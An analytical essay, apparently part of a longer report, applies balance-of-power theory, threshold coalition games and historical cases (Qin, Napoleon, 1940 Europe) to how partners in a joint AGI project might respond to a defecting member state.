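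These events do not settle the argument, because the United States may have slipped back below the threshold by 2014, or strong states may keep resisting locally even when they cannot overturn the leader. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, still argues that the world is unipolar and that there is little balancing, because other countries cannot match American power by joining together. The claim that states submit beyond a certain point becomes hard to disprove if every act of defiance can count either as balancing or as something less.

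The American case also shows that states may "submit" to a leader and still be free to ignore its requests. In 2010 the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, urged European governments to spend more on their armed forces, and they declined. Fiammenghi explains that they saw no threat in a country willing to pay for much of their security. A defector that demanded control over its partners' laws or armies would be asking for far more, and some partners might resist even with poor odds.

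The United States also gained its lead differently than a defector would. The Soviet Union kept up a rough balance with the United States for decades and then collapsed unexpectedly, which left the Americans far ahead without a final struggle. A defector could not count on its former partners collapsing, so it would have to grow past the first threshold while they were watching.

### A worked example of the closing window

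Suppose that the defector starts with one third of all relevant capability and doubles it every six months, while the rest, taken together, double theirs every 12. If the defector has 1 unit at the start, the others have 2. After *t* months the ratio between them is

defector / others = ½ × 2^(*t*/12).

| Months | Defector | All others | Defector's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 33% |
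| 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 37% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 41% |
| 8.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 24 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 67% |

By Fiammenghi's estimates, the defector is strong enough to provoke a coalition from the start and becomes too strong for one after about eight and a half months. Even a coalition that wasted nothing would have only 12 months. The other partners' own capability doubles in the first year, which could make the danger easy to miss if they watch their own progress instead of the gap with the defector.

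The length of the window depends mostly on the difference between the two growth rates. If the defector doubled its capability every nine months instead of six, it would need almost 26 months to reach 45%. If it doubled every three months, it would need less than three months. The embargo considered earlier took 21 months from the first breach to slow the defector's work. Even if that breach came just as the defector reached one third, the embargo would take effect in time against a defector that doubled every nine months, but too late against the other two.

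Resistance can be useful even if it does not reverse the lead. Suppose that after six months the others slow the defector to their own pace, so that both sides double every 12 months. The defector's share then stays at 41%, below the absolute threshold. But the others would have to keep up the pressure indefinitely, because the defector would start gaining again as soon as they eased it.

If the partners acted sooner, they would have more time. A defector with one sixth of the total, as in the example of six equal states, would need almost 16 months at the original growth rates to reach one third. It would be easiest to stop during those months, but the curve predicts no general balancing then, because the trouble of organising a coalition still seems greater than the danger. To use that time, the partners would have to react to the broken agreement itself, before the defector's size alarmed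 them.

Defections from the coalition would shorten the window abruptly. If the other two thirds in the worked example initially belonged to five equal partners, each would hold about 13% of the total. If one of them joined the defector, the defector's side would rise from 33% to almost 47%, passing the 45% mark on the first day. If that partner merely stayed out, the window would shrink less, but the defector would hold 45% of the strength still in the contest after less than five months.

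### How far the curve can be trusted for AI

Historians can roughly compare armies by counting soldiers, but there is no similar measure for AI. A state might own 60% of the world's AI chips, have only slightly better models than its rivals, and command a tenth of the world's soldiers, and each figure would put it on a different part of the curve. The thresholds refer to military capability, so the state's position depends on how much military strength its AI provides, which outsiders may not know until someone uses it.

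The thresholds are also only about 12 percentage points apart. If the defector's true share were 40%, a partner that underestimated it by ten points would see no need for a coalition, and one that overestimated it by ten would think it was too late. Both might stay out even though resistance could still have worked.

The threshold also depends on which states are counted. If the joint project's members together held 40% of the world's capability, a defector with half of the project's share would hold only a fifth of the world's. It could then be too strong for its former partners but not for a wider coalition. Fiammenghi's figures apply to a whole system of states, so if outsiders were willing to help the partners, it would take a more powerful defector to make them submit.

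Another convenient assumption is that the defector's power grows smoothly. A breakthrough could carry it from below one third to above 45% within weeks, particularly if the defector had worked in secret. Fiammenghi accepts that a state may rise too fast for others to oppose it effectively. The partners would then go from complacency to submission without resisting in between.

Nuclear weapons raise a more basic problem. The European data cover centuries in which a state that lost a war could lose its independence, but a state that can destroy its attacker's cities may survive even when it is much weaker. Nuno Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that one state's dominance can last in a nuclear world, depending partly on how destructive a war with a rising challenger would be. The prospect of a very destructive war could weaken both halves of the curve. A nuclear-armed member would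 have less need to join a coalition early on or to submit later, because the defector could not easily conquer it.

That protection would last only as long as the deterrent worked. If the defector's AI could find hidden submarines or shoot down nearly every missile, a nuclear-armed partner could suddenly lose its safety, whatever the defector's share of total capability. The point at which it submitted would depend on when it stopped trusting its own weapons. Partners without nuclear weapons would lack this protection unless an ally extended it to them, and might give in much earlier.

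## How does each member's choice depend on what the others do?

Fiammenghi's curve describes how states respond as a group when one of them grows too strong. But governments decide separately, and each has to guess what the others will do. Five partners that could stop the defector together might still fail, either because each hopes the others will resist without its help or because each doubts that the others will resist at all.

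### A game with five members

Suppose each of the five chooses whether to resist without knowing what the others have chosen. They stop the defector if at least *k* of them resist, and otherwise it wins. Each member gets one of four payoffs, where a higher number is better.

| | Defector fails | Defector wins |
|---|---|---|
| Member resists | 7 | 0 |
| Member stands aside | 10 | 4 |

A member does best by standing aside while others successfully resist the defector, because it keeps its independence and loses nothing. A member that resists successfully also keeps its independence, but it loses trade and risks retaliation. If the defector wins, members that accommodated it become its dependents on tolerable terms, while those that fought it must accept whatever terms it imposes. The order of these payoffs seems reasonable, but their sizes are only illustrative.

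One member's choice changes the outcome only if exactly *k* − 1 of the other four resist. In that case it gets 7 by resisting instead of 4, a gain of 3. Otherwise resisting leaves it worse off, by 3 if more of the others resist, because its effort is unnecessary, and by 4 if fewer do, because the resistance fails anyway.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. With *k* = 3, there is an equilibrium in which exactly three members resist. Each of the three gets 7, and would get only 4 if it stopped resisting and let the defector win. The other two get 10, and would get only 7 if they helped. Four resisters is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could stop resisting and the defector would still fail. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody resists, since a lone resister would get 0 instead of 4.

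With *k* = 5, no member can free-ride, because the defector wins if even one fails to resist. It is an equilibrium for all five to resist, which is worth 7 to each, and also for none to resist, which is worth 4 to each. With *k* = 6, the five would lose even if they all resisted, so each does best to accommodate the defector, whatever the others do, as it would beyond Fiammenghi's absolute threshold.

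So for every *k* from two to five, the same governments with the same preferences could either stop the defector or give in to it. Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), also doubts that states have any general tendency to balance. He distinguishes three responses to a threat: shifting a state's own resources into defence, seeking a compromise, and drawing on allies' resources. In the threshold game, rearmament and alliance both count as resistance, and members cannot choose a compromise short of giving in.

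### How a growing lead raises the threshold

The resisters need enough combined strength to match the defector, so the number needed, *k*, rises as the defector grows. Suppose the defector starts level with each of the other five members and doubles its capability every six months, while they double theirs every 12. Suppose also that a coalition wastes 18% of its strength, the amount implied by Fiammenghi's 45% threshold. Each resister then contributes 0.82 of a member's full strength, and *k* is the smallest whole number for which 0.82 × *k* is at least the defector's strength, measured as a multiple of one resister's full strength.

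| Months since the breach | Defector's strength (one member = 1) | *k* | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8.5 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 2 | Two resist, or none |
| 8.5 to 15.5 | 1.6 to 2.5 | 3 | Three resist, or none |
| 15.5 to 20.5 | 2.5 to 3.3 | 4 | Four resist, or none |
| 20.5 to 24.5 | 3.3 to 4.1 | 5 | All five resist, or none |
| After 24.5 | Above 4.1 | 6 | None |

Stopping the defector takes more members as time passes, and each stage is shorter than the one before. Any two members could stop it during roughly the first eight months, but the stage that requires all five lasts less than four months. When the defector reaches Fiammenghi's security threshold, after almost 16 months, stopping it already takes four members.

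### Leaving the work to others

In the early stages, the main danger is buck-passing. Waltz thought that a world of several great powers was prone to both this and the opposite mistake, in which states chain themselves to reckless allies whose survival they think they need. Christensen and Snyder (1990) pointed out in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that a theory predicting both mistakes gives a government little guidance, and they wanted to know when to expect each.

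Whether states support an ally or leave the fighting to others depends on whether their leaders believe attack or defence has the advantage. If attack looks easy, an ally might fall before help arrives, so its partners promise support in advance and fight from the first day. If defence looks strong, each government expects the others to hold out without its help. It also expects the war to exhaust even a victorious aggressor, while states that stayed out keep their full strength.

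Christensen and Snyder use this to explain why Europe's powers behaved differently before the two world wars. In 1914 they expected quick, decisive victories and stood by their allies almost unconditionally. By the 1930s, years of trench warfare in the First World War had led them to expect any attack to be slow and costly. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was the occasion for Britain to take the lead. Stalin also passed the buck. Christensen and Snyder cite a biographer who thought Stalin's major blunder was to expect Britain and France to hold their ground for a long time.

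Leaders had the military facts almost exactly wrong both times, so beliefs mattered more than technology. Two cases can't prove a general rule, especially two chosen for their opposite outcomes. But Christensen and Snyder rule out some obvious alternative explanations. Ideological distrust, for example, can't fully explain why France and the Soviet Union failed to ally in the 1930s, because republican France had formed a tight alliance with tsarist Russia.

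In the threshold game, a member that thinks the defector is easy to contain believes that *k* is low, and will expect two or three others to manage without it even if the true number is five. A defector could therefore gain by understating its lead, so that its former partners leave containment to each other, or by overstating it, so that they give up.

Goodwill would not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose *k* = 3 and a member thinks that each of the other four will resist with the same probability, independently of the rest. Resisting gains the member 3 if exactly two others resist and loses it at least 3 otherwise, so resisting is worthwhile only if the probability of exactly two others resisting is above one half. That probability is never more than 3/8, so the member should stand aside however likely the others are to resist. The same is true for *k* = 2 and *k* = 4. The five governments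 would have to agree in advance on who resists, because deciding separately would produce the right number of resisters only by luck.

Agreeing on who resists could be unpleasant when only three of the five members are needed to stop the defector (*k* = 3). If the members announced their choices one after another and couldn't take them back, the first two would declare neutrality, and the other three would have to resist because the defector would win if any of them refused. Each government would therefore want to announce its neutrality before the others did. If all five were needed (*k* = 5), the same procedure would help the coalition. The last member would resist if the first four had, and each of the others could work this out, so all five would resist.

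### Making bystanders pay

The resisters could also punish members that stood aside, for example by restricting trade with them or reducing their share of the joint project. Suppose this cuts a bystander's payoff from 10 to 5 when the defector fails. With *k* = 3, a fourth member now gets 7 from helping and only 5 from free riding, so it prefers to help, and so does a fifth. The equilibrium with exactly three resisters disappears, and either all five resist or none does.

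The penalty must be large enough to bring the bystander's payoff below 7. If it only fell to 8, standing aside would still be better than helping. A penalty that makes all five members resist also lowers their total payoff, because five resisters get 35 points between them, while three resisters and two free riders would get 41 (3 × 7 + 2 × 10). If the members could reliably pick three volunteers, they would do better without a penalty.

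The penalty's main benefit is that the members no longer have to choose who will resist. With the penalty and *k* = 3, a member should resist if it thinks each of the others is at least about 45% likely to resist. Without the penalty, no level of trust in the others is enough to justify resisting. If all five resist, the coalition would also still win if two dropped out.

The penalty works only if members believe that the coalition will survive to impose it and will choose to do so. After a victory, the resisters might prefer to restore trade with a neutral partner rather than punish it. When *k* = 5 the penalty is useless, because a single bystander ensures that the defector wins, and no victorious coalition is left to punish anyone.

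### When it takes all five

With *k* = 5, a member that resists gets 7 if all the other four do and 0 if any of them doesn't. If it accommodates, it gets 4 for certain. Let *p* be the probability that all four others resist. Resisting pays if

7*p* > 4, so *p* > 4/7, or about 57%.

If the other four members choose independently and each resists with probability *q*, then *p* = *q*⁴, and resisting makes sense for a government only if *q* is above the fourth root of 4/7, about 0.87. A government that was 80% sure of each of its four partners would be only 41% sure of all of them and should give in. All five might be willing to resist if the others did, but still give in because none is sure enough that the others will resist.

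Assuming that the partners decide independently is pessimistic. If the other four would all follow the same leading member in resisting or giving in, 57% confidence that this one government would resist would be enough. The defector can raise the required reliability by offering better terms. If accommodation were worth 6 instead of 4, each partner would have to be about 96% reliable. If the defector treated its dependents so badly that accommodation was worth only 2, 73% would be enough, which would make it easier for its opponents to trust each other.

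Chain-ganging, as Christensen and Snyder describe it, can happen when each member is indispensable, because the others can't restrain a member by threatening to stay out. If one partner sabotaged the defector's data centres without consulting anyone, the rest might have to support that partner against retaliation, since they could not win without it. France took this risk after 1911, when Russia had given it only lukewarm support in a crisis with Germany over Morocco. French leaders feared facing Germany alone more than they feared a war over Russia's interests in the Balkans. Some partners in an AI coalition might judge the risk differently and accommodate the defector, partly to avoid being dragged into a war.

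### How small doubts can decide the outcome

The analysis so far assumes that every member knows *k*. In reality, each member would estimate it from its own intelligence about the defector, and the estimates would differ. Economists analyse such situations as global games, which they have used to study bank runs, where each depositor's best choice also depends on what the others do. A well-known result is that a small amount of private uncertainty can leave a single equilibrium where there would otherwise be two.

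In the version with a penalty on bystanders, suppose that each member resists if its estimate of the defector's lead is below some cut-off. A member whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off doesn't know whether the others' estimates are higher or lower than its own. It should therefore treat every number of other resisters, from none to four, as equally likely. With *k* = 2, its average gain from resisting is

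(−4 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = +1.

A member that resists loses 4 if nobody else does, gains 3 if its help is decisive, and gains 2 by avoiding the penalty if the others would have won without it. The table repeats this calculation for each *k* and also shows the trust required when members know *k* and expect the others to choose independently.

| *k* | How likely each of the others must be to resist | Average gain from resisting at the cut-off |
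|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any probability will do | +2.2 |
| 2 | 20% | +1.0 |
| 3 | 45% | −0.2 |
| 4 | 67% | −1.4 |
| 5 | 87% | −2.6 |
| 6 | No probability is enough | −4.0 |

The gain turns negative between *k* = 2 and *k* = 3. If the members had small private doubts, they would therefore all resist while two resisters were enough and all give in once three were needed, even though all five would be better off resisting together up to *k* = 5. In the earlier timetable, resistance would then collapse less than nine months after the breach, instead of about 24.

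The exact point depends on the payoffs. The figure for *k* = 3 is so close to zero that it would become positive if a slightly harsher penalty left bystanders with less than 4.5. The calculation does not apply to the original payoffs, because they allow free riding, which may make a member want to do the opposite of what the others do.

A more promising qualification is that the doubts have to be private. If all five members relied on the same reliable assessment of the defector's strength, and each knew the others did too, they could again expect each other to resist. A shared estimate could therefore be valuable even if it were no more accurate than their separate ones.

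### Acting now or later

A government can also put off resisting, intending to act once the danger is clearer. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), conclude from a formal model that states are more tempted to wait in this way than to leave resistance to others. Like Christensen and Snyder, they use the 1930s as evidence. In their account, Britain and France were more inclined to wait than to rely on each other, because they hoped that rearmament would let them confront Germany more successfully in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938.

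The two accounts are hard to separate, because a state that waits also leaves others to face the danger in the meantime. But waiting has an advantage over buck-passing, which works only if another state confronts the threat. A state that waits may succeed even if nobody does, since the threat might fade. Savic and Shirkey add that a state may want to save its resources for a later effort, and that leaders tend to care less about burdens they can postpone.

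The payoffs of the threshold game can give a rough value for delay. Suppose the five could act as one and succeed today, for 7 each. If they wait, there is a probability *s* that the lead stalls by itself, which is worth 10 to each because they keep their independence for free. If it doesn't stall, there is a probability *r* that they can still stop the defector, for 7. Otherwise they accommodate it, for 4. Waiting is worth

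10*s* + (1 − *s*)(4 + 3*r*),

which is more than 7 when *s* > (1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*).

If members are certain to have another chance to act (*r* = 1), any possibility of a stall justifies waiting. If they have an even chance of another opportunity (*r* = 0.5), waiting is justified only if the probability of a stall (*s*) is above one third. If this is their last chance (*r* = 0), *s* must be above one half. Members who consider the lead near-decisive should put *s* below one half and *r* close to zero, so on these payoffs they should act. But a government whose experts predict a technical plateau could sincerely put *s* at 60% and wait.

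Delay also changes the problem the members face. At first, three of them could stop the defector, so some might leave the effort to others. If they wait until it takes all five, free riding is no longer a concern, but they need to trust each other far more, just after watching each other do nothing.

### Not knowing how strong the defector is

Savic and Shirkey argue that doubt about a rising state's capabilities causes more trouble than doubt about its intentions, which is what governments and scholars usually worry about most. A state that knows its opponent's strength can work out how large a response it would need if the opponent proved hostile, but a state unsure of that strength can't, even if it is certain of the hostility. As an example of managing doubt about intentions, they cite the American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Ronald Reagan never trusted Soviet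 intentions, but he could accept the treaty because each side could monitor what the other did.

Their argument fits the threshold game well. Doubt about the defector's intentions affects how much a member expects to gain from accommodating it, and the member can estimate this without considering the other four. Doubt about the defector's capabilities means that no member knows *k*, or therefore how many partners it needs.

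Suppose three members are ready to resist under the original payoffs, with no penalty on bystanders. Everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that three will be enough and a 40% chance that four are needed. Each of the three expects 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 from resisting, slightly more than the 4 it would get by dropping out. A fourth member would make success certain and get 7 by joining, but it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 from standing aside. It therefore stays out, which leaves the coalition with a 40% chance of failing.

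Savic and Shirkey take no position on whether capabilities are easier to observe than intentions. If a member broke away from an AGI project, its capabilities might well be harder to observe. The breach would give the partners some evidence about its intentions, but they would have to infer how capable its best unreleased systems were from its chips, its electricity use and stolen or published results. Inspectors inside its data centres would help a great deal, though a state that had just broken its agreement would probably have expelled them.

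### Buying safety by strengthening the defector

A member that expected no help might try to save itself by making the defector stronger. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, studied this kind of bargain in a model where states can attack each other and absorb each other's resources. He and later modellers call a system stable if every state can guarantee its survival. *Balance of Power and System Stability* contrasts this with resource stability, in which each state can also keep all its resources. A state in a stable system may therefore survive by giving up some of its resources.

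Powell and Emerson Niou each told Wagner that a state under attack could give one of its attackers enough to bring that attacker to exactly half of all resources in the system. A state with half is safe because all the others together can only match it, but it can't defeat them as long as they stay united. The victim would lose less this way than by letting the attack continue.

Wagner added the condition that the transfer must be complete before the other attacker can respond. If that attacker has time to make a counter-offer, it and the victim would both prefer to join forces against the state that was about to receive the resources. By analogy, a partner that wanted to secure its safety by handing over a shipment of chips would have to act quickly and quietly, because the other members could offer it something better if they learned of the plan in time.

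The bargain looks dangerous with an AI defector even if it succeeds. Letting the defector hold half of all power is safe only if the coalition against it loses none of its own power in working together, and Fiammenghi puts the absolute threshold below half. The defector would also keep growing, so a gift that made the members safe this year could ruin them the next. *The Balance of Power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) extended the theory to cover growing resources and preventive war, so modellers do not have to treat the division of power as fixed.

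Wagner's explanation of why weak states survive is more encouraging. States that attack a victim together have to worry about how to divide it, because an ally that takes too much becomes the next threat. A member tempted to help the defector subdue the other four would face a similar risk, since there might be no one left to restrain the defector afterwards.

He also found that a greater ability to make binding agreements can make a system less stable. This is probably because states that trust each other's promises can safely agree to divide a third state between them. Reliable promises would help the five partners stay united, but they would also help the defector win one of them over, since that member could count on getting what it was promised.

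### Unequal members and an active defector

Suppose now that one of the five members makes equipment that the defector can't replace. That member has the weight of three ordinary members, and stopping the defector takes a combined weight of five. The large member and any two of the others can do it, but the four small ones can't do it alone. The large member therefore can't pass the buck, while two of the small ones can. Waltz similarly argued that neither Cold War superpower could leave its small allies to resist the other, because none of them was strong enough.

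The large member would also be the obvious target for the defector's offers. Even among equals, the defector needs to win over fewer governments as *k* rises. If all five are willing to resist, it has to persuade three of them to stay neutral when *k* = 3, two when *k* = 4, and one when *k* = 5. This could help explain why Fiammenghi expects a rising state to pay the largest subsidies shortly before it becomes too strong to stop, since a single payment can then break the whole coalition.

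The defector might not be deterred even by a coalition it expected to form. Savic and Shirkey argue that threats to balance work best against a state that wants an advantage over others, because balancing takes that advantage away. A state that values its new capability for its own sake loses less when others balance against it. A government that defected to revive its economy might accept an opposing military alliance, although trade sanctions would still hurt it.

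States outside the project could also change *k*, the number of members needed to stop the defector. If it took all five members to stop the defector and an outside power as strong as two of them joined the effort, *k* would fall from five to three. Each member would no longer need to be nearly certain that all the others would resist, but two members could now free-ride, and each might hope to be one of them.

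## What did states do when one power came close to dominating the rest?

In the threshold game, the same five governments can either stop the defector or give in to it, and we can't predict which from the payoffs alone. We can get some guidance from history, but most of the evidence so far comes from modern Europe and the Cold War. Scholars developed balance-of-power theory largely to explain European history, so its success there is weak evidence that it holds elsewhere.

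### Outside modern Europe, one state often won

In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked for evidence in other periods and continents. Three of the nine scholars also edited *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007), which has eight case studies. These cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Greek states as Rome rose, Rome's own expansion, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

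The contributors tested the claims that states resist when another state threatens to dominate them all, and that this resistance leaves most systems with several great powers most of the time. An alliance counted as balancing only if it aimed to check the state that might dominate the whole system. A government that sided with that state against a local rival counted as bandwagoning, even if its reasons were defensive. States could also balance by arming themselves or copying the leader's technology and institutions.

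The outcome in these cases was repeatedly "hegemony, not balance". Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, which can fall well short of conquest. A hegemon need not control every other state, since even Rome had independent neighbours such as the Parthian Empire. The outcomes alone would have refuted balance-of-power theory, but the contributors also checked whether states had tried to balance and failed.

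Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the balance of power and concluded that together they are strong evidence against treating such a balance as the normal condition of world politics. He also distinguished theories of balancing, which concern what states do, from theories of power balances, which concern how power ends up distributed. Similarly, in the AGI project, all five members might resist the defector and still lose, or the defector might fail because its research stalled, even if no one resisted it.

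Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing might fail. As in the threshold game, each state prefers to leave the balancing to others, and a rising power can reward some of them for staying out. States also often can't tell which power to fear most. If several powers want to dominate, a coalition that weakens one may make it easier for another to succeed. Distance makes the threat harder to judge, because a government may reasonably side with a strong but distant power against a slightly weaker neighbor and discover too late that the distant power was more dangerous.

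The partners in an AGI project would know which member had left, but if a superpower outside the project was also racing for AGI, some of them might fear it more than the defector and support the defector to counter it. By the book's definition this would be bandwagoning, even though they would call it balancing.

New powers arriving from the edge of the system could help preserve a balance, as when Russia and later the United States joined Europe's wars. Strong local identity could also help, because it makes conquered peoples harder to rule. The arrival of new powers resembles the case in the threshold game where an outside power reduces the number of members needed to stop the defector.

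### Schroeder's case against balancing in Europe

Even in Europe, states may have balanced less than the theory implies. Schroeder studied about three centuries of European politics and concluded that states more often hid from a threat or joined it than balanced against it. He found that they also tried what he called transcending, dealing with a threat through shared rules or institutions. During a 1785 crisis in the Holy Roman Empire, for example, some of the smallest German states appealed to international law and tried to form their own union because they could not stop Prussia or Austria by force.

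Other states saw a chance to gain. William III of England, famous for opposing Louis XIV, also made a deal with him to divide the Spanish inheritance. After Peter the Great defeated the Swedish army, smaller powers joined Russia, mainly to get a share of Sweden's empire.

Colin and Miriam Elman challenged Schroeder's conclusions in *History vs. Neo-realism*, an exchange with him (Elman, Elman and Schroeder 1995). They accept his evidence that states, taken together, do not generally balance. But they argue that the governments in his cases were still responding to the power around them and choosing what they thought would work. From 1600 to 1713, for example, most states realised they could not fight France on equal terms, so they did not balance against it.

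This suggests that a state's choice may depend more on how it sees its chances than on the size of the threat. The bids for dominance by Qin, Napoleon and Hitler provide a rough test.

### Qin and its six rivals

For more than three centuries, the states of ancient China kept any one of them from dominating the rest, much as Waltz would expect. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* describes how a coalition led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BC, how Jin checked Chu again in 632, and how Qi later stopped Wei from subduing its neighbours. An alliance then crushed Qi in 284. But by 221 BC, Qin had conquered all the other states.

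Qin was once one of the weaker great powers. In 356 BC it began reforms that included universal conscription, promotion by merit, and grants of land to registered men, whom it then taxed heavily. Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power in the three centuries before the reforms, and it started 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC.

Other states responded jointly to those 51 wars only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the three that beat it did not win decisively enough to stop its rise. Its six main rivals (Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao) spent much of their strength fighting each other, and attacks among them account for 27 of the 95 wars.

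Qin's lead did not look large at first, because Qi was stronger until 288 BC. The other states had several neighbours to fear, and Qin took advantage of this by turning the coalitions of the time against Qi. Qin was unmistakably the main threat only after Qi's ruin in 284, and by then Han and Wei had lost their best troops.

Qin broke up several coalitions by making an offer to one member of each. In 312 BC Chu and Qi were the two strongest states and were allied with each other. Qin's king promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if it would abandon Qi. Chu agreed, but Qin gave it only six *li*. Chu's king was so angry that he made two poorly planned attacks. He lost both and had to give up 600 *li* of his own land, and Qi did not intervene.

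Zhao's choice in 279 BC is harder to excuse. Qin was about to invade Chu and wanted peace with Zhao so that nobody would attack it from behind. Zhao agreed, although the danger from Qin had been plain for five years and Zhao had a strong army. Qin took the western half of Chu, then attacked Zhao in 262. Zhao held out for two years, until Qin bribed officials at the Zhao court to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed, and Zhao then suffered a crushing defeat in 260.

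By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states could no longer match it even together. This is close to where Fiammenghi puts his absolute threshold. But in 247 an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance dissolved, and no effective coalition formed again. So the threshold, if there was one, depended on the coalition's command as well as its combined strength.

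The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these decades, thought both available policies led to ruin. A state that submitted to Qin would lose its land piece by piece, and one that kept rescuing weak neighbours would exhaust its army. The states of Han and Wei had become so demoralised that they ceded territory without fighting.

Qin's strategist Li Si still worried about another coalition. He advised the king to finish the conquest quickly, before the other states could recover, and Qin combined its campaigns with generous bribes. The six states fell one after another between 230 and 221 BC. In their last years they mobilised whole populations, including women and teenagers, but each fought alone.

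### Europe under Napoleon

Qin had improved on reforms its neighbours already knew, so for decades it did not look especially dangerous. Revolutionary France, by contrast, alarmed other states almost at once. Its mass conscription was new to Europe, and Hui thinks this novelty provoked stronger opposition. Europe's powers fought France in a series of coalitions from 1792 to 1815.

Most of the coalitions against Napoleon collapsed. Rosecrance and Lo (1996), in *Balancing, Stability, and War*, consider him as great a threat to the international system as the Soviet Union was after 1945. Yet they find that states did not balance against him until 1813, even though, in their view, his opponents had far greater resources and military conditions favoured defence. They attribute this failure to his mixture of threats and rewards. Each victory made his threats more credible, and states that stayed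 out of a coalition could expect something in return.

In this account, the continental powers gave in to France even though together they could have beaten it. They faced France one at a time, and each had little reason to count on the others' help.

In *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, Whiteneck (2001) objects that most of these states submitted only after losing a war. Austria made peace after defeats at Marengo and Hohenlinden in 1800, Austerlitz in 1805, and Wagram in 1809. Prussia became a French satellite after Jena in 1806, and Russia came to terms after Friedland in 1807. Whiteneck writes that Spain's choice was to "join or die". He thinks it is misleading to say that governments in this position chose Napoleon's side.

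Whiteneck is right that a state forced to join by defeat differs from one that joins for profit, but his argument doesn't cover every case. Russia left the war in 1800 without a decisive defeat, largely because of the erratic Tsar Paul. Prussia stayed out of the coalition of 1798 to 1802. Whiteneck attributes this to exhaustion from earlier fighting, but a state that stays out because it is exhausted is still hiding. By his own count, Prussia spent only eight years at war with France, compared with 13 for Austria and 22 for Britain.

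Whiteneck gives Britain most of the credit for holding resistance to France together. He adapts Rosecrance and Lo's game, in which France either offers a continental state a reward or threatens to punish it, and the state decides whether to join a coalition. France always does better by threatening, so the outcome depends only on how the state ranks its options under threat, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

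| When France threatens | Value of staying out | Value of joining the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Britain is not actively engaged | 2 | 1 |
| Britain is actively engaged | 1 | 4 |

In the game, a threatened state joins if British money, ships and troops make it less vulnerable, and otherwise stays out. The rankings are Whiteneck's own reading of the history, so the game illustrates his argument but doesn't test it.

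British help was probably necessary, but it was not enough to unite the other powers against Napoleon. Britain paid its allies £9.5 million in subsidies between 1793 and 1802, and £23.25 million between 1803 and 1812. Its army had also been fighting in Portugal and Spain since 1808. Yet in 1812 Austria and Prussia both supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia.

Austria went to war with France in 1809 because its leaders overestimated their chances. According to Fiammenghi, Austria would have preferred to fight as part of a coalition, but Metternich returned from Paris with encouraging news and persuaded the government to go to war. Austria then fought almost alone and lost.

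Napoleon mobilised about 600,000 men for his Russian campaign in 1812, half of them from his allies. He lost most of this army, which changed expectations across Europe. Prussia changed sides early in 1813. Austria first tried to mediate and joined the coalition in August. Bavaria, which had gained land and a royal crown under Napoleon, deserted him in October, days before his defeat at Leipzig.

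These governments learned from the retreat from Moscow that Napoleon could lose. They already knew he was dangerous, and if anything he was less dangerous in 1813 than he had been two years earlier.

They could act on this quickly because they still had armies. Hui points out that Napoleon depended on the states he had beaten for men and supplies, so he had to leave their forces intact. Qin relied on its own population and slaughtered defeated soldiers so that its rivals would not recover. An AI defector could do the equivalent by taking its partners' chips or hiring away their researchers. Partners that kept both could still change sides if the defector suffered a setback, but without them they would have little to contribute.

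### Europe in 1940

In less than three months in the spring of 1940, Germany occupied Denmark and Norway, overran the Low Countries and defeated France. By late June, Germany controlled the coast from northern Norway to the Spanish border, and Britain was the only major power still fighting it.

Italy signed a military alliance with Germany in May 1939 but stayed out when war began that September. It declared war on 10 June 1940, four days before German troops entered Paris. Mussolini already had the alliance and his ambitions in 1939, but by June 1940 France was clearly losing.

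Hungary and Romania were bitter rivals, but both joined Germany's pact with Italy and Japan in November 1940, three days apart. Hungary had gained most from German favour, including northern Transylvania, which Germany and Italy had awarded it in August at Romania's expense. Romania had relied on a guarantee from Britain and France, but the fall of France made the guarantee almost worthless, and the Soviet Union seized two Romanian provinces within days of the French armistice. Romania then renounced the guarantee and turned to Germany, because it feared the Soviet Union and could not risk leaving Hungary as Germany's only friend in the region.

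Two quarrelling members of an AGI project could end up in the same position. If one approached the defector, the other might follow, if only to stop the first from using the defector's help against it.

Sweden and Switzerland stayed neutral but made concessions that gave Germany much of what it wanted. Sweden kept selling Germany iron ore, and in July 1940 it began to let German soldiers on leave travel to and from Norway on its railways. Switzerland, surrounded by Germany, Italy and their conquests, sold Germany arms and extended it credit while preparing to defend the Alps.

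Britain came closer to negotiating with Germany than its later reputation suggests. In late May 1940 the war cabinet argued over whether to explore terms through Italy, as the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted. The chiefs of staff advised that Britain might hold out as long as its air force survived, but had little hope of winning without full economic support from the United States. Churchill argued that even if Britain fought on and lost, it would get terms no worse than it could get by asking now, and the cabinet decided to keep fighting.

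As Germany began to lose the war, its partners started withdrawing their support. Sweden ended the troop transit in August 1943, and Italy announced an armistice in September. Romania changed sides in August 1944 as the Soviet army advanced. Hungary's regent tried to do the same in October, but German troops already occupied the country and removed him from power.

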